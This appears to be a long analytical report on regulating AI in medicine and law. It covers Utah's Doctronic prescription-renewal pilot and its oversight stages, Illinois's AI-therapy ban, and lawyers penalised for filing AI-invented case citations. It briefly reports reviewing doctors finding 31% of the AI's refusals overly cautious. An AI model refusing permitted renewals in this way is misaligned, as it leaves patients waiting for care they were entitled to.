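Utah has gone further with AI in medicine than in law, where no firm in the state's legal sandbox ever served a client without a lawyer involved. Since the start of 2026, an AI service called Doctronic has assessed whether Utah residents may renew their prescriptions, a decision that state law reserves for licensed clinicians. Seven months later, doctors working for Doctronic were still approving each renewal, but the company's agreement with the state sets out when they can stop.

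### An office that can suspend the rules

The Utah legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can offer a company a regulatory mitigation agreement, in which the state promises not to enforce specific rules for a fixed time while the company tests an AI product and reports the results. The office is separate from the Utah Supreme Court's legal sandbox and accepts applications from any industry. Polsinelli's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes two earlier agreements, one with ElizaChat for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and one with Dentacor for software that helps diagnose dental conditions.

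Supporters like the speed of this approach. *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that an agency with a general power to waive rules can sidestep professional groups that would lobby against each reform. It concedes that deals with single companies risk favouritism and are hard to scale, and proposes eventually replacing them with waivers for any product that meets a performance benchmark.

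Doctronic and the state signed their contract in October 2025. Its published text, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), relaxes the rules in three ways:

- The state's licensing division will not treat Doctronic as practising without a licence when its AI authorises a renewal.
- Doctronic's AI escapes some duties of telehealth providers. For example, it does not have to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.
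- The division will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, if the clinician had no direct contact with the patient.

Utah's regulator has taken the unusual step of agreeing in advance not to hold clinicians answerable for having their names on the AI system's prescriptions. A doctor who reviewed a renewal carelessly might still face discipline, because that doctor would have done more than lend a name. The English solicitors' regulator, by contrast, let Garfield.Law operate because named solicitors answer for everything its system produces.

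The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Without an extension, it would have expired in late October 2026. The service was still open in November, so the office has presumably extended the agreement.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Suppose the bakery owner lives in Utah and takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. She opens an account and acknowledges a notice saying that she is dealing with AI and can complain to the state. She proves her identity through a verification company and photographs her pill bottle. Doctronic checks that the name on the label is hers, then looks for a more recent prescription on Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions. If it finds a different dose, a doctor takes over.

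The AI then confirms what she takes and why, and asks whether the drug is working. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health, and whether she has had the blood tests the drug requires. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The price is $4, according to *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's newsletter Nonalgorithmic.

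The AI must hand the case to a doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, if information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine. She or her pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point. After a limited number of renewals, she has to see a clinician in person or by video.

The signed list covers 192 drugs. Most are routine treatments for conditions such as high cholesterol and asthma, but the list also includes the antidepressant sertraline, the blood thinner apixaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Doctronic left out controlled substances and injections.

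The signed list is less cautious than some descriptions suggest. It includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that doctors adjust using blood tests, and painkillers such as celecoxib. Yet Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* reported that it excludes medicines for pain. The state has since removed one drug, according to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, but the slides do not name the drug.

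### When doctors stop checking

Under Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a doctor reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription reaches the pharmacy, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month, and Doctronic analyses the cases passed to doctors every quarter.

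Even if doctors found no unsafe approvals among 250 patients, the state could be 95% confident only that the true rate of such approvals was below about 1.2%. Finding none among 1,250 patients would lower that limit to about 0.24%. The 250 patients would average little more than one for each of the 192 drugs, so the AI could start renewing many drugs on its own before a doctor had checked any renewals of those drugs.

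The state may be applying a stricter count. JD Supra and Nonalgorithmic describe 250 reviews for each drug class. The signed list has at least nine classes, so doctors would check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. That would help explain why they were still approving every renewal after seven months.

The next stage, however, may be looser than the agreement, which requires a review of every case at that stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will instead sample 10% of cases. The AI office's director can amend the safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division, so such a change could have happened without public comment.

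### The published results

Nearly all the performance figures come from Doctronic. Before launch, the company gave the state a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Its two founders were among the study's authors. The AI and the clinician agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and on treatment in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

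In May, the state published results for the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare summarises. Later figures come from Doctronic's reports to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained these and the radio station KUER published them in October.

| Period | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| First three months | No serious safety incidents | Doctronic's reports to the state, plus any from the public |
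| First five months | AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases | Doctronic |
| First five months | First reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those renewals; first or second doctor agreed with 97% | Doctronic's doctors |
| First five months | Doctors agreed with 69% of the AI's refusals and called 31% overly cautious | Doctronic's doctors |
| January–September | 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600 | Doctronic |
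| January–September | 13 renewals that raised safety concerns, where both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI | Reviewing doctors, in Doctronic's data |

The 97% figure overstates how well the system performed. A second doctor looked at a renewal only when the first had asked for more information, so the second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Both doctors also judged the renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask an important question.

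The 13 safety cases are the most informative result. If the doctors reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed, it was wrong in more than 2% of them. If they reviewed all 2,317 requests, it was wrong in about 0.6%. Doctors checked renewals in advance for most or all of this period, so they probably stopped most of the 13 before a pharmacist saw them. If they had checked only 5–10% of renewals, they would have seen about one of the 13.

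The AI's caution also makes patients wait for a doctor they may not need. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might be sensible, but the agreement rates so far were measured on the more cautious version, so doctors would need to check the new version too.

In an early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy disclosed that outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office judged that safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It had received customer support enquiries but no safety complaints. It had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotal examples such as service in several languages and at any hour. No later count of complaints appears to be public.

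No independent evaluator appears to have published results. In October, ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing Doctronic's data for the state. The same month, the state announced outside evaluators and new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

### Objections from doctors and the replies

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked for the programme to be suspended immediately. Its members said they learned of the agreement only after the service launched. They argued that each renewal requires a new clinical decision, because patients may need a different dose or may have developed side effects, and those who keep renewing without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years.

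The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their changes. The response also complained that 11 of the 14 board members had acted outside a public meeting. The two sides have since formed a joint working group. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists and that none was a doctor.

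The state's reply addressed the current stage, but the board was worried about where the programme was heading. The American College of Physicians made that concern explicit, arguing that high agreement with reviewing doctors does not by itself show that a tool is safe to use without them. The 13 cases support this argument, because reviewing doctors can catch errors that would reach patients once that review ends.

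Nonalgorithmic reports that researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* raised a different problem. Nothing public showed that Doctronic could see a patient's laboratory results or a doctor's notes, and "[r]ules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Suppose the bakery owner had a blood test last month that showed high potassium, a known risk with lisinopril, but she hasn't read her doctor's message about it. The AI asks whether she has had her tests, and she truthfully answers yes. It finds no conflict and approves the renewal. A reviewing doctor who sees only those answers may approve it too.

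The strongest reply is that ordinary renewals can be just as careless. Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) likewise used the information that people renewing prescriptions normally have as its benchmark when considering whether to require access to health records. But a doctor who renews without a conversation can usually still open the patient's file. Independent doctors with full records could settle the point by reviewing a sample of Doctronic's renewals and a sample from ordinary clinics. None of the published figures includes such a comparison. The state's slides mention improved requirements on record access but give no details.

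### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Under the agreement, Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its service. If the bakery owner were harmed, they would keep every legal remedy against the company, as any patient would. Doctronic must also cover the state's losses if someone sues the state over the pilot. The licensing division cannot punish the AI or the clinician whose name is on the prescription as long as both stay within the terms. Its main sanction is to end the agreement and return to normal enforcement.

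The agreement does not require insurance. Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy that covers its AI, according to company officials quoted by Medical Economics, but nothing in the agreement would stop it from cancelling the policy.

Doctronic's terms of service may also limit a patient's right to sue. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers found that the terms deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages, and send each dispute to individual arbitration. A court might refuse to enforce such terms, but the patient would have to litigate to find out. The researchers also objected that nobody is clearly accountable. Nonalgorithmic reports that when a doctor renews a prescription wrongly, a named clinician with a licence and an insurer is responsible, whereas responsibility for an automated renewal is spread across the developer, a contracted doctor, the state, the pharmacy and the patient.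 According to the state's slides, Doctronic's terms have changed "to clarify liability", but the slides don't give the new wording.

Utah has closed much of this gap for newer companies. In October it approved Nolla Health, whose AI issues first prescriptions for acne, a bigger step than renewing prescriptions written by someone else. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists pilots by Legion and August AI. Nolla's contract, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), forbids it to disclaim or limit its legal liability for harm caused by the AI's output and requires it to submit its terms to the state before launch. The liability clause does not mention arbitration, so Nolla might still try to keep patients out of court. The contract also binds the parent company and its subsidiary jointly,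 which removes a problem common among AI-run law firms, where the regulator licenses one company and a sister company builds the software.

### Federal law and the bill in Congress

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe it. Naming a human prescriber may formally satisfy that requirement, which would explain why Utah kept one. But if the AI made the decision and the prescriber never reviewed it, a court could find that no licensed practitioner had prescribed the drug. Excluding controlled substances avoids further federal rules that require prescribers of those drugs to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration.

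The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software, but only if it advises a health professional who can independently check the reasons for its advice. Software that answers a patient and sends an order to a pharmacy fits that exemption poorly. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). It could still decide to do so, and Utah's agreement would give Doctronic no defence.

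The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would remove the doubt about prescribing. It would count an AI system as a licensed practitioner if the state had authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. Doctronic has something close to the state's permission but does not appear to have the FDA's. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and does not appear to have advanced. It will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027. It does not cover who would pay for the AI's mistakes or who could discipline it.

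### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois took the opposite approach from Utah. In August 2025 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and for support such as preparing notes, but they remain fully responsible for that use. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

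Under the Illinois act, a licensed therapist is clearly responsible for any lawful service. But the ban covers good systems as well as bad ones, and it gives the state no way to find out which are good. The act also exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and it is unclear how far it covers general chatbots that people use for emotional support. The state can easily enforce the act against a company that markets its product as therapy, but people who confide in a general chatbot may be no better protected than before.

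### From a contract to a statute

On 24 November 2026 Utah's AI office published a draft law for the legislature's 2027 session that would replace one-off contracts with general rules. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft sorts clinical AI into three categories by what happens before a clinician decides. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider has made the decision. A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Doctronic would probably move through all three categories as its doctors become less involved.

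The draft also defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Reading one renewal in ten would not count as meaningful review of the other nine. The English solicitors' regulator has given firms no comparable definition for AI. Utah's draft allows unreviewed work but holds the company accountable for it as a provider, with no protection from a malpractice claim. The office describes the text as "not set in stone", and the bill has no number yet.

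Legal regulators have mostly avoided this choice by holding a lawyer responsible for the AI's work or, in Utah's proposed exception for legal tools, by requiring notices. Under that exception, a company could advise a tenant about an eviction without submitting its terms of service to anyone, whereas to prescribe an acne cream in Utah, Nolla has to accept liability for the harm its AI causes.

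## Discipline: penalties for AI-generated court filings

When judges and regulators punish lawyers for mistakes made by AI, the mistake is nearly always a fabricated citation in a court document. *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury, made the problem famous. His lawyers, at the New York firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, used ChatGPT to research their response to the airline's request to dismiss the claim. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers filed copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

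On 22 June 2023 the judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith by defending the fake cases after they had reason to doubt them. The fine was a court sanction, so both lawyers could still practise, but regulators have more recently begun to suspend licences over the same mistake.

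### From a false filing to a lost licence

Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, was suspended for citing fake AI-generated cases and for other ethics violations. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she was representing a security company in a lawsuit against the city, and that in spring 2025 she filed a brief opposing the city's request for dismissal. About two weeks later, the city told the court that four of the cases she cited did not exist.

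The judge gave the lawyer until September to produce the four cases or explain why she could not. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a contempt hearing, she offered three other cases with similar names and did not admit using AI until the judge asked. In October the court fined her $7,500 and ordered her to send its decision to the Cleveland bar association.

The association brought a complaint covering five client matters to the state's disciplinary board, which held a hearing in March 2026 and recommended suspension. On 24 November 2026, about a year and a half after the brief, the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely. The four fake cases were only part of the reason. She had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, including one for malpractice.

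Besides imposing fines and costs orders, judges can strike out the document or dismiss the case, which can hurt the client more than the lawyer. In June 2026 the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition because of false citations (OPB, *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*, 2026).

A judge dealing with a false citation mainly wants to protect the case before the court. A regulator has to decide whether the lawyer is safe to practise, so it can also examine what the lawyer said afterwards and how the lawyer treated other clients.

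### 2,184 known cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

Charlotin's list generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on invented material. It therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored without comment. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI.

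A lawyer was involved in 864 of the cases, about 40%. Most of the others presumably involved people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. Courts can still penalise them. In 2024, a Missouri appeals court ordered one litigant who had filed a brief with 22 fictitious citations to pay $10,000 towards the other side's legal fees.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun in England

The leading English ruling is the Divisional Court's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which covers two cases. In the first, Sarah Forey, a very junior barrister, worked with Haringey Law Centre on a homeless man's claim against a London council. Her written argument cited five cases that did not exist. In an earlier ruling on the claim, *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, the judge, Ritchie (2025), ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. He did not decide whether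 she had used AI.

The Divisional Court went further and considered contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison. Edge (2025), who represented the law centre, explains that the court saw only two possibilities. Either Forey had deliberately included fake citations, or she had used AI and then falsely denied it in her evidence. Both were serious enough for proceedings, but the court chose not to begin them, partly because she was so junior. It referred her to the barristers' regulator and asked it to look into her supervisors as well. It also referred the law centre's solicitor to the SRA.

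In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun claimed about £90 million from Qatar National Bank. He did some of the legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, used it in court documents without checking it. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The court accepted that Hussain had not known this, so it found no grounds for contempt, but it referred him to the SRA. Solicitors can therefore be answerable for AI-generated research even if they did not use the AI tool themselves.

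The court said that a judge who finds false citations will probably need to refer the lawyer to the regulator. It also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that, in future hearings, it would ask whether they had done enough to prevent the problem. Immigration judges have since applied the same approach to supervisors. The Upper Tribunal (2026) said that representatives fail in their duty if they knowingly or recklessly give it false information, or fail to supervise colleagues for whom they are responsible.

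### Nebraska: a brief with 20 faulty authorities

Greg Lake, an Omaha lawyer, represented Jason Regan in an appeal against the terms of his divorce. The lawyer for Regan's former wife told the court that Lake's brief was full of false citations. Lake blamed a cracked laptop screen and careless copying from a legal database, and later said he had filed the wrong draft. He denied using AI.

In *Prososki v. Regan*, decided on 20 March 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found problems with 20 authorities cited in a brief. The court did not decide whether AI was responsible, because it considered that the existing rules applied in the same way regardless. It called the explanation that the wrong draft had been filed not credible, struck out the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer, Lake, to the state's disciplinary office. In fairness to Regan, it checked the divorce judgment for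 obvious errors and found none.

The court also agreed with other courts that a lawyer who fails to review a brief and check its law can break the rule against "knowingly" making a false statement of law to a court. It added that a lawyer can break the separate rule against dishonesty without intending to deceive. On this reading, a lawyer who files an AI agent's draft without reading it may be guilty of more than carelessness.

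News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026) reported 57 errors in 63 citations, but according to Vaquill AI's *Nebraska AI License Suspension* (2026), that figure came from the opposing lawyer, not the court. The March ruling did not suspend Lake. According to local television, the chief justice suspended him in April with a one-page order that applies until further notice. Two days earlier, in a statement arguing against suspension, Lake had admitted for the first time that he used AI. The reasons for the suspension do not appear to be public, so it is unclear how much the fake citations and his denials each contributed.

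### Lee, Leslie and Kumar

Mary Hyun-Sook Lee, a Toronto lawyer with 30 years' experience, had an unblemished record until 2025. Thiele (2026), in *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence*, describes a written argument that she prepared with ChatGPT for a client in a family dispute. Three of the four cases it linked to did not exist, and in the fourth the court had decided the opposite of what she claimed. When the judge could not find the cases and asked whether she had used ChatGPT, she said no. She later blamed a law student, but when the Law Society of Ontario asked for the student's name, she admitted that there was no student and that she had written the document herself.

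The Law Society Tribunal suspended Lee for six months in July 2026 and ordered her to pay C$10,000. Law Times' *‘Out of character’* reports that the tribunal was concerned by her reckless use of AI but "extremely troubled" by her repeated lies. It also took into account that she was remorseful and had kept representing a client with little money for free after legal aid stopped. Lee and the Law Society had jointly proposed the six-month suspension. She still faces contempt proceedings.

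Georgia prosecutor Deborah Leslie used AI to draft briefs in the appeal of Hannah Payne, who was seeking a new trial in a murder case. ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports that the state supreme court noticed false citations and asked for an explanation. Leslie then acknowledged that she had also used AI to draft the trial court's order denying Payne a new trial. The supreme court barred Leslie from appearing before it for six months, a narrower penalty than Lee's suspension from all practice.

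Abishek Kumar, a foreign lawyer registered to practise in England, received the most severe penalty of these three. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal in London removed him from the register. He was before the tribunal because he had been convicted of knowingly employing someone with no right to work in the UK. His written response to that charge contained citations that AI had invented, which led to a second charge. According to ComplexDiscovery, nobody accused him of dishonesty. Canadian Lawyer's *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* reports that the tribunal considered either charge enough on its own to justify removing him.

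The table below compares these cases with two lesser suspensions that Vaquill AI describes, those of Zachariah Crabill in Colorado and Faisal Ahmed in Minnesota.

| Lawyer and forum | Error | Dishonesty | Penalty | Who paid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mata's two lawyers, federal court in New York | At least six invented cases | Defended the cases and filed fake copies | $5,000 | Both lawyers and their firm, jointly |
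| Crabill, Colorado | False citations from ChatGPT | Blamed an intern, then admitted using ChatGPT | Suspension for a year and a day, of which 90 days to serve | The lawyer |
| Forey, High Court in London | Five invented cases | Court rejected her account | £2,000 and referral to her regulator | The barrister; the law centre paid another £2,000 |
| Hussain, High Court in London | 18 invented cases | None found | Referral to the SRA | The solicitor |
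| Lake, Nebraska | 20 faulty authorities, four of them invented | Denied using AI until April 2026 | Brief struck out, appeal dismissed, temporary suspension | The lawyer, and his client through the lost appeal |
| Lee, Ontario | Three invented cases, one misdescribed | Lied to the court and the regulator | Six-month suspension and C$10,000 | The lawyer, a sole practitioner |
| Leslie, Georgia | Invented and wrong citations | Acknowledged using AI after the court asked | Six-month ban from the state supreme court | The prosecutor |
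| Wilson, Ohio | Four invented cases, seven misdescribed | Evaded the court's questions | $7,500, then indefinite suspension, partly for other misconduct | The lawyer |
| Ahmed, Minnesota | Two invented cases | None mentioned | 30-day suspension agreed; still awaiting court approval in October 2026 | The lawyer |
| Kumar, London | Invented citations in his own defence | None alleged | Removal from the register; criminal conviction also at issue | The lawyer |

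### The error and the lie

Dishonesty seems to explain much of the difference between the penalties. Ahmed agreed to 30 days, and Vaquill AI's account mentions no lie. Crabill blamed an intern and had to serve 90 days. Lee lied to both the court and her regulator and received six months, and her tribunal said the lies troubled it more than the false citations. Castel fined Mata's lawyers partly for defending the fake cases.

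Regulators have good reason to treat lying about an error as worse than the error. If a lawyer admits the error at once, the judge and the opponent can correct it with little time or expense. Lee invented a student, which sent the court and the Law Society looking for someone who did not exist. A false explanation also hides how the mistake happened, which makes it harder for a regulator to tell whether the lawyer will repeat it.

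The pattern is less certain because the sample is small, the penalties came from jurisdictions with different practices, and Lee's and Ahmed's penalties were partly negotiated. Kumar's case also weakens it, because he lost his registration although nobody alleged dishonesty. His tribunal may have been harsher because he made the error while answering a disciplinary charge, but its statement about the citations means that a lawyer in England can't assume that honest carelessness will lead only to a fine.

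A lawyer who withdraws a false citation on the day someone points it out may also never face a disciplinary charge, so lawyers who lied would make up a larger share of the published disciplinary cases than of all lawyers who made the error. If so, admitting the error quickly protects lawyers even more than the table suggests.

### Signers, supervisors, firms and software makers

In almost every case, the person punished was the lawyer who wrote or signed the document. The law firm in Mata and Haringey Law Centre are the only organisations penalised in the ten rows. Several of the other cases may have had no separate firm to punish. For example, Lee worked alone, and Leslie worked for a public prosecutor. American regulators also rarely discipline firms.

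A firm with good systems may escape a penalty even when its lawyers do not. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers from the large firm Butler Snow and removed them from a case over citations that ChatGPT had invented. Only one of the three had used ChatGPT. The judge did not penalise the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and investigated quickly after the errors were discovered.

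That result rewards firms for having policies and checking that lawyers follow them. It also leaves individual lawyers with all the blame when they break those policies. This is fair when a lawyer secretly uses a chatbot the firm has forbidden. It would be much less fair at an AI-run firm, where the firm chooses the agents, sets how many drafts each lawyer must approve, and profits from the speed.

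No software maker paid a penalty in any of the ten cases. Judges can sanction the parties and lawyers in a case, and licensing bodies can discipline only licence holders. OpenAI was not a party, a lawyer or a licence holder when ChatGPT invented Lee's cases. Anyone who wants to hold a developer responsible has to sue it, as Nippon Life has done in Illinois.

The SRA responded to the English cases on 17 August 2026 with a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). A warning notice creates no new rules, but a solicitor who disregards one risks discipline. The SRA had received reports from senior judges, and some solicitors had reported themselves. It was also concerned about solicitors putting confidential client information into AI tools without proper safeguards, and warned that paying for a tool does not guarantee the information is safe.

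The notice states that "AI has no separate legal personality" and that solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. The SRA uses this premise to keep responsibility with the solicitor, while OpenAI uses nearly the same premise in Illinois to avoid responsibility. Both positions can be legally correct because the solicitor has a licence and OpenAI does not.

Under the SRA's notice, those who may be in breach when a false citation reaches a court include the solicitor who filed it, a supervisor who did not review the work adequately, and the firm, if its systems were poor. The SRA also reminds compliance officers of their duties, but does not explain how it would divide blame among all these parties. The notice's clearest practical demand is that solicitors should be assured that every case they name is genuine, relevant and verifiable. Checking the citations in only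 a sample of court documents would clearly fall short of this.

### Whether penalties have reduced the errors

The number of known cases kept rising as penalties grew. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) compared Charlotin's totals for June and December 2025, and later totals extend the comparison:

| Date | Cases in the database | New cases per day since the previous date |
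|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The daily rate of new cases nearly doubled after 2025 and then stopped rising. This could be a first sign that penalties, publicity or better software are having an effect, especially if more people were using AI for court documents throughout 2026. But the daily figures are based on when Charlotin added the cases, not when lawyers filed the documents, so the flat rate could reflect how fast courts write decisions and how fast he can record them.

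Better detection might also explain some of the earlier rise. eDiscovery Today doubts this, because better detection should have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But few people recheck the citations in a finished case, so the absence of those extra cases is weaker evidence than it seems.

Fines have not ended the problem. A federal court in Oregon imposed a $110,000 penalty on a lawyer, which is thought to be the highest yet, according to OPB. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* concluded from the number of similar cases that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers.

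Some lawyers made this error when their own licences were already at stake. Kumar was answering a disciplinary charge. In Ontario, Shahryar Mazaheri relied on AI-invented material to challenge the suspension of his licence, and in June 2026 the tribunal ordered him to pay the Law Society C$31,150. If the risk to their licences did not make these lawyers check their filings, larger fines may do little to make other lawyers check theirs.

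Penalties can deter only people who know about the danger. Lee told investigators that she had not known AI could invent cases until the judge confronted her. That excuse was more plausible in spring 2025 than it is now. In its 2026 ruling, the Upper Tribunal noted that the press had reported Ayinde widely and that the Law Society had since published guidance.

Checking may work better than punishment. The Nebraska judges noted that a simple search, including in the courts' free online library, would have exposed many of Lake's errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Courts could go further and run every document they receive through a citation checker, such as the one Charlotin has built. Researchers could also use a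 checker to better test whether penalties work, by running it on a random sample of court documents from each year and comparing the share with false citations.

### Why these cases say little about AI-run firms

None of the ten cases involved an AI-run firm. Where the facts are known, the lawyer or client had put questions to a chatbot and failed to check the answers. Lee, for example, was short of time and filed at the last minute. An AI-run firm can build checks into its system so that they don't depend on a lawyer remembering them. Garfield.Law avoids this error because its system cannot propose case law.

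Lake's brief shows how far automatic checks could go. The 20 faulty authorities in the court's list fall into three groups:

- Four were cases that did not exist.
- Six had incorrect citations, and most of these also had invented quotations or did not support Lake's point.
- Ten were real cases, statutes or court rules with correct citations. Eight of these had invented quotations, and the other two did not support the point.

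A program that looked up each citation should flag the first ten errors, and one that searched for each quotation in the original text should flag another eight. Someone would have to read the cases to find the remaining two. An AI-run firm could run both programs on every document at almost no cost, so it would have little excuse for filing an invented case.

Specialist legal research tools do not eliminate errors. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found false or misleading answers in 17–33% of responses from leading tools, though current tools are probably better than those tested. As invented cases become rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors will be misreadings of real law. These would be harder to find, and judges may treat them as weak arguments and never report them.

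AI also invents material other than case law. In *2026 Ohio 965* (2026), an Ohio appeals court dealt with a lawyer whose employee had used AI and produced inflammatory quotations that a prosecutor never said. The lawyer told the court he had taken steps to prevent a repeat and offered it a new firm policy on AI. The court could discover the error because it had the transcript. A false statement about what a client said in a private meeting would be much harder to disprove.

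Court documents get unusually close scrutiny because an opponent gains by finding a mistake, a judge has to rely on the document, and anyone can look up a published case. Errors still get through. The trial court in Georgia adopted the order that Leslie had drafted with AI, and the problem came to light only on appeal. Most legal work gets no such scrutiny. If an agent leaves one loan out of the release in the bakery owner's buyout agreement, there is no citation to look up and no judge reviewing the agreement. The lender has no reason to point out the omission because it gains from it.

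Disciplinary records will make AI look most dangerous in litigation because people are most likely to catch its mistakes there. The records cannot show whether AI-run firms that draft contracts, wills or visa applications are safer than those that run court cases.

The published cases also offer little guidance on disciplining an AI-run firm that behaves honestly. Suppose a firm tests its agents, keeps full records and reads a sample of their work, but a faulty update puts the same false statement of law into 300 court documents. The solicitor in charge reports the error the day she discovers it. Under the Nebraska court's reading, a lawyer who did not review each document might still have "knowingly" misled a court 300 times. The SRA might treat the same facts as one failure of the firm's systems. Neither has published a decision on facts like these.

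## Compensation: who pays when AI-run work harms a client

Professional discipline can stop a careless lawyer from practising, but it rarely returns a client's money. To recover it, the client needs a legal claim against someone who can pay. If an AI agent made the mistake, whether she has such a claim depends largely on who ran the agent.

Suppose a hotel owes a bakery owner £9,000 for wedding cakes, and the invoice gives the due date as 08/05/2020. In England that means 8 May, so her six years to sue end in May 2026. An AI agent reads the date in the American order, as 5 August, and starts the claim in July 2026. The hotel objects that the claim is late, and the court dismisses it.

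A court would value the lost claim at what she would have recovered, less a discount for the chance of losing. The hotel had no other defence and plenty of money, so her loss is close to the full £9,000.

### Claims against a law firm

If a licensed AI-run firm handled a client's debt claim, the client can sue it for breach of contract or for negligence. English law treats the firm's contract as including a promise to use reasonable care and skill, and negligence law imposes almost the same duty. The test for both is whether the firm did what a reasonable body of competent solicitors would have done. If the firm had promised to start the claim by a particular date, missing that date would be a breach of contract however careful the firm had been.

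Missed deadlines are a common cause of negligence claims, according to *SRA’s New Supervision Guidance Following Mazur* (Revell and Devin, 2026). If a paralegal had misread the invoice, the client would have a simple case. The paralegal would have been careless, and the firm is liable for its employees' mistakes under the rule of vicarious liability.

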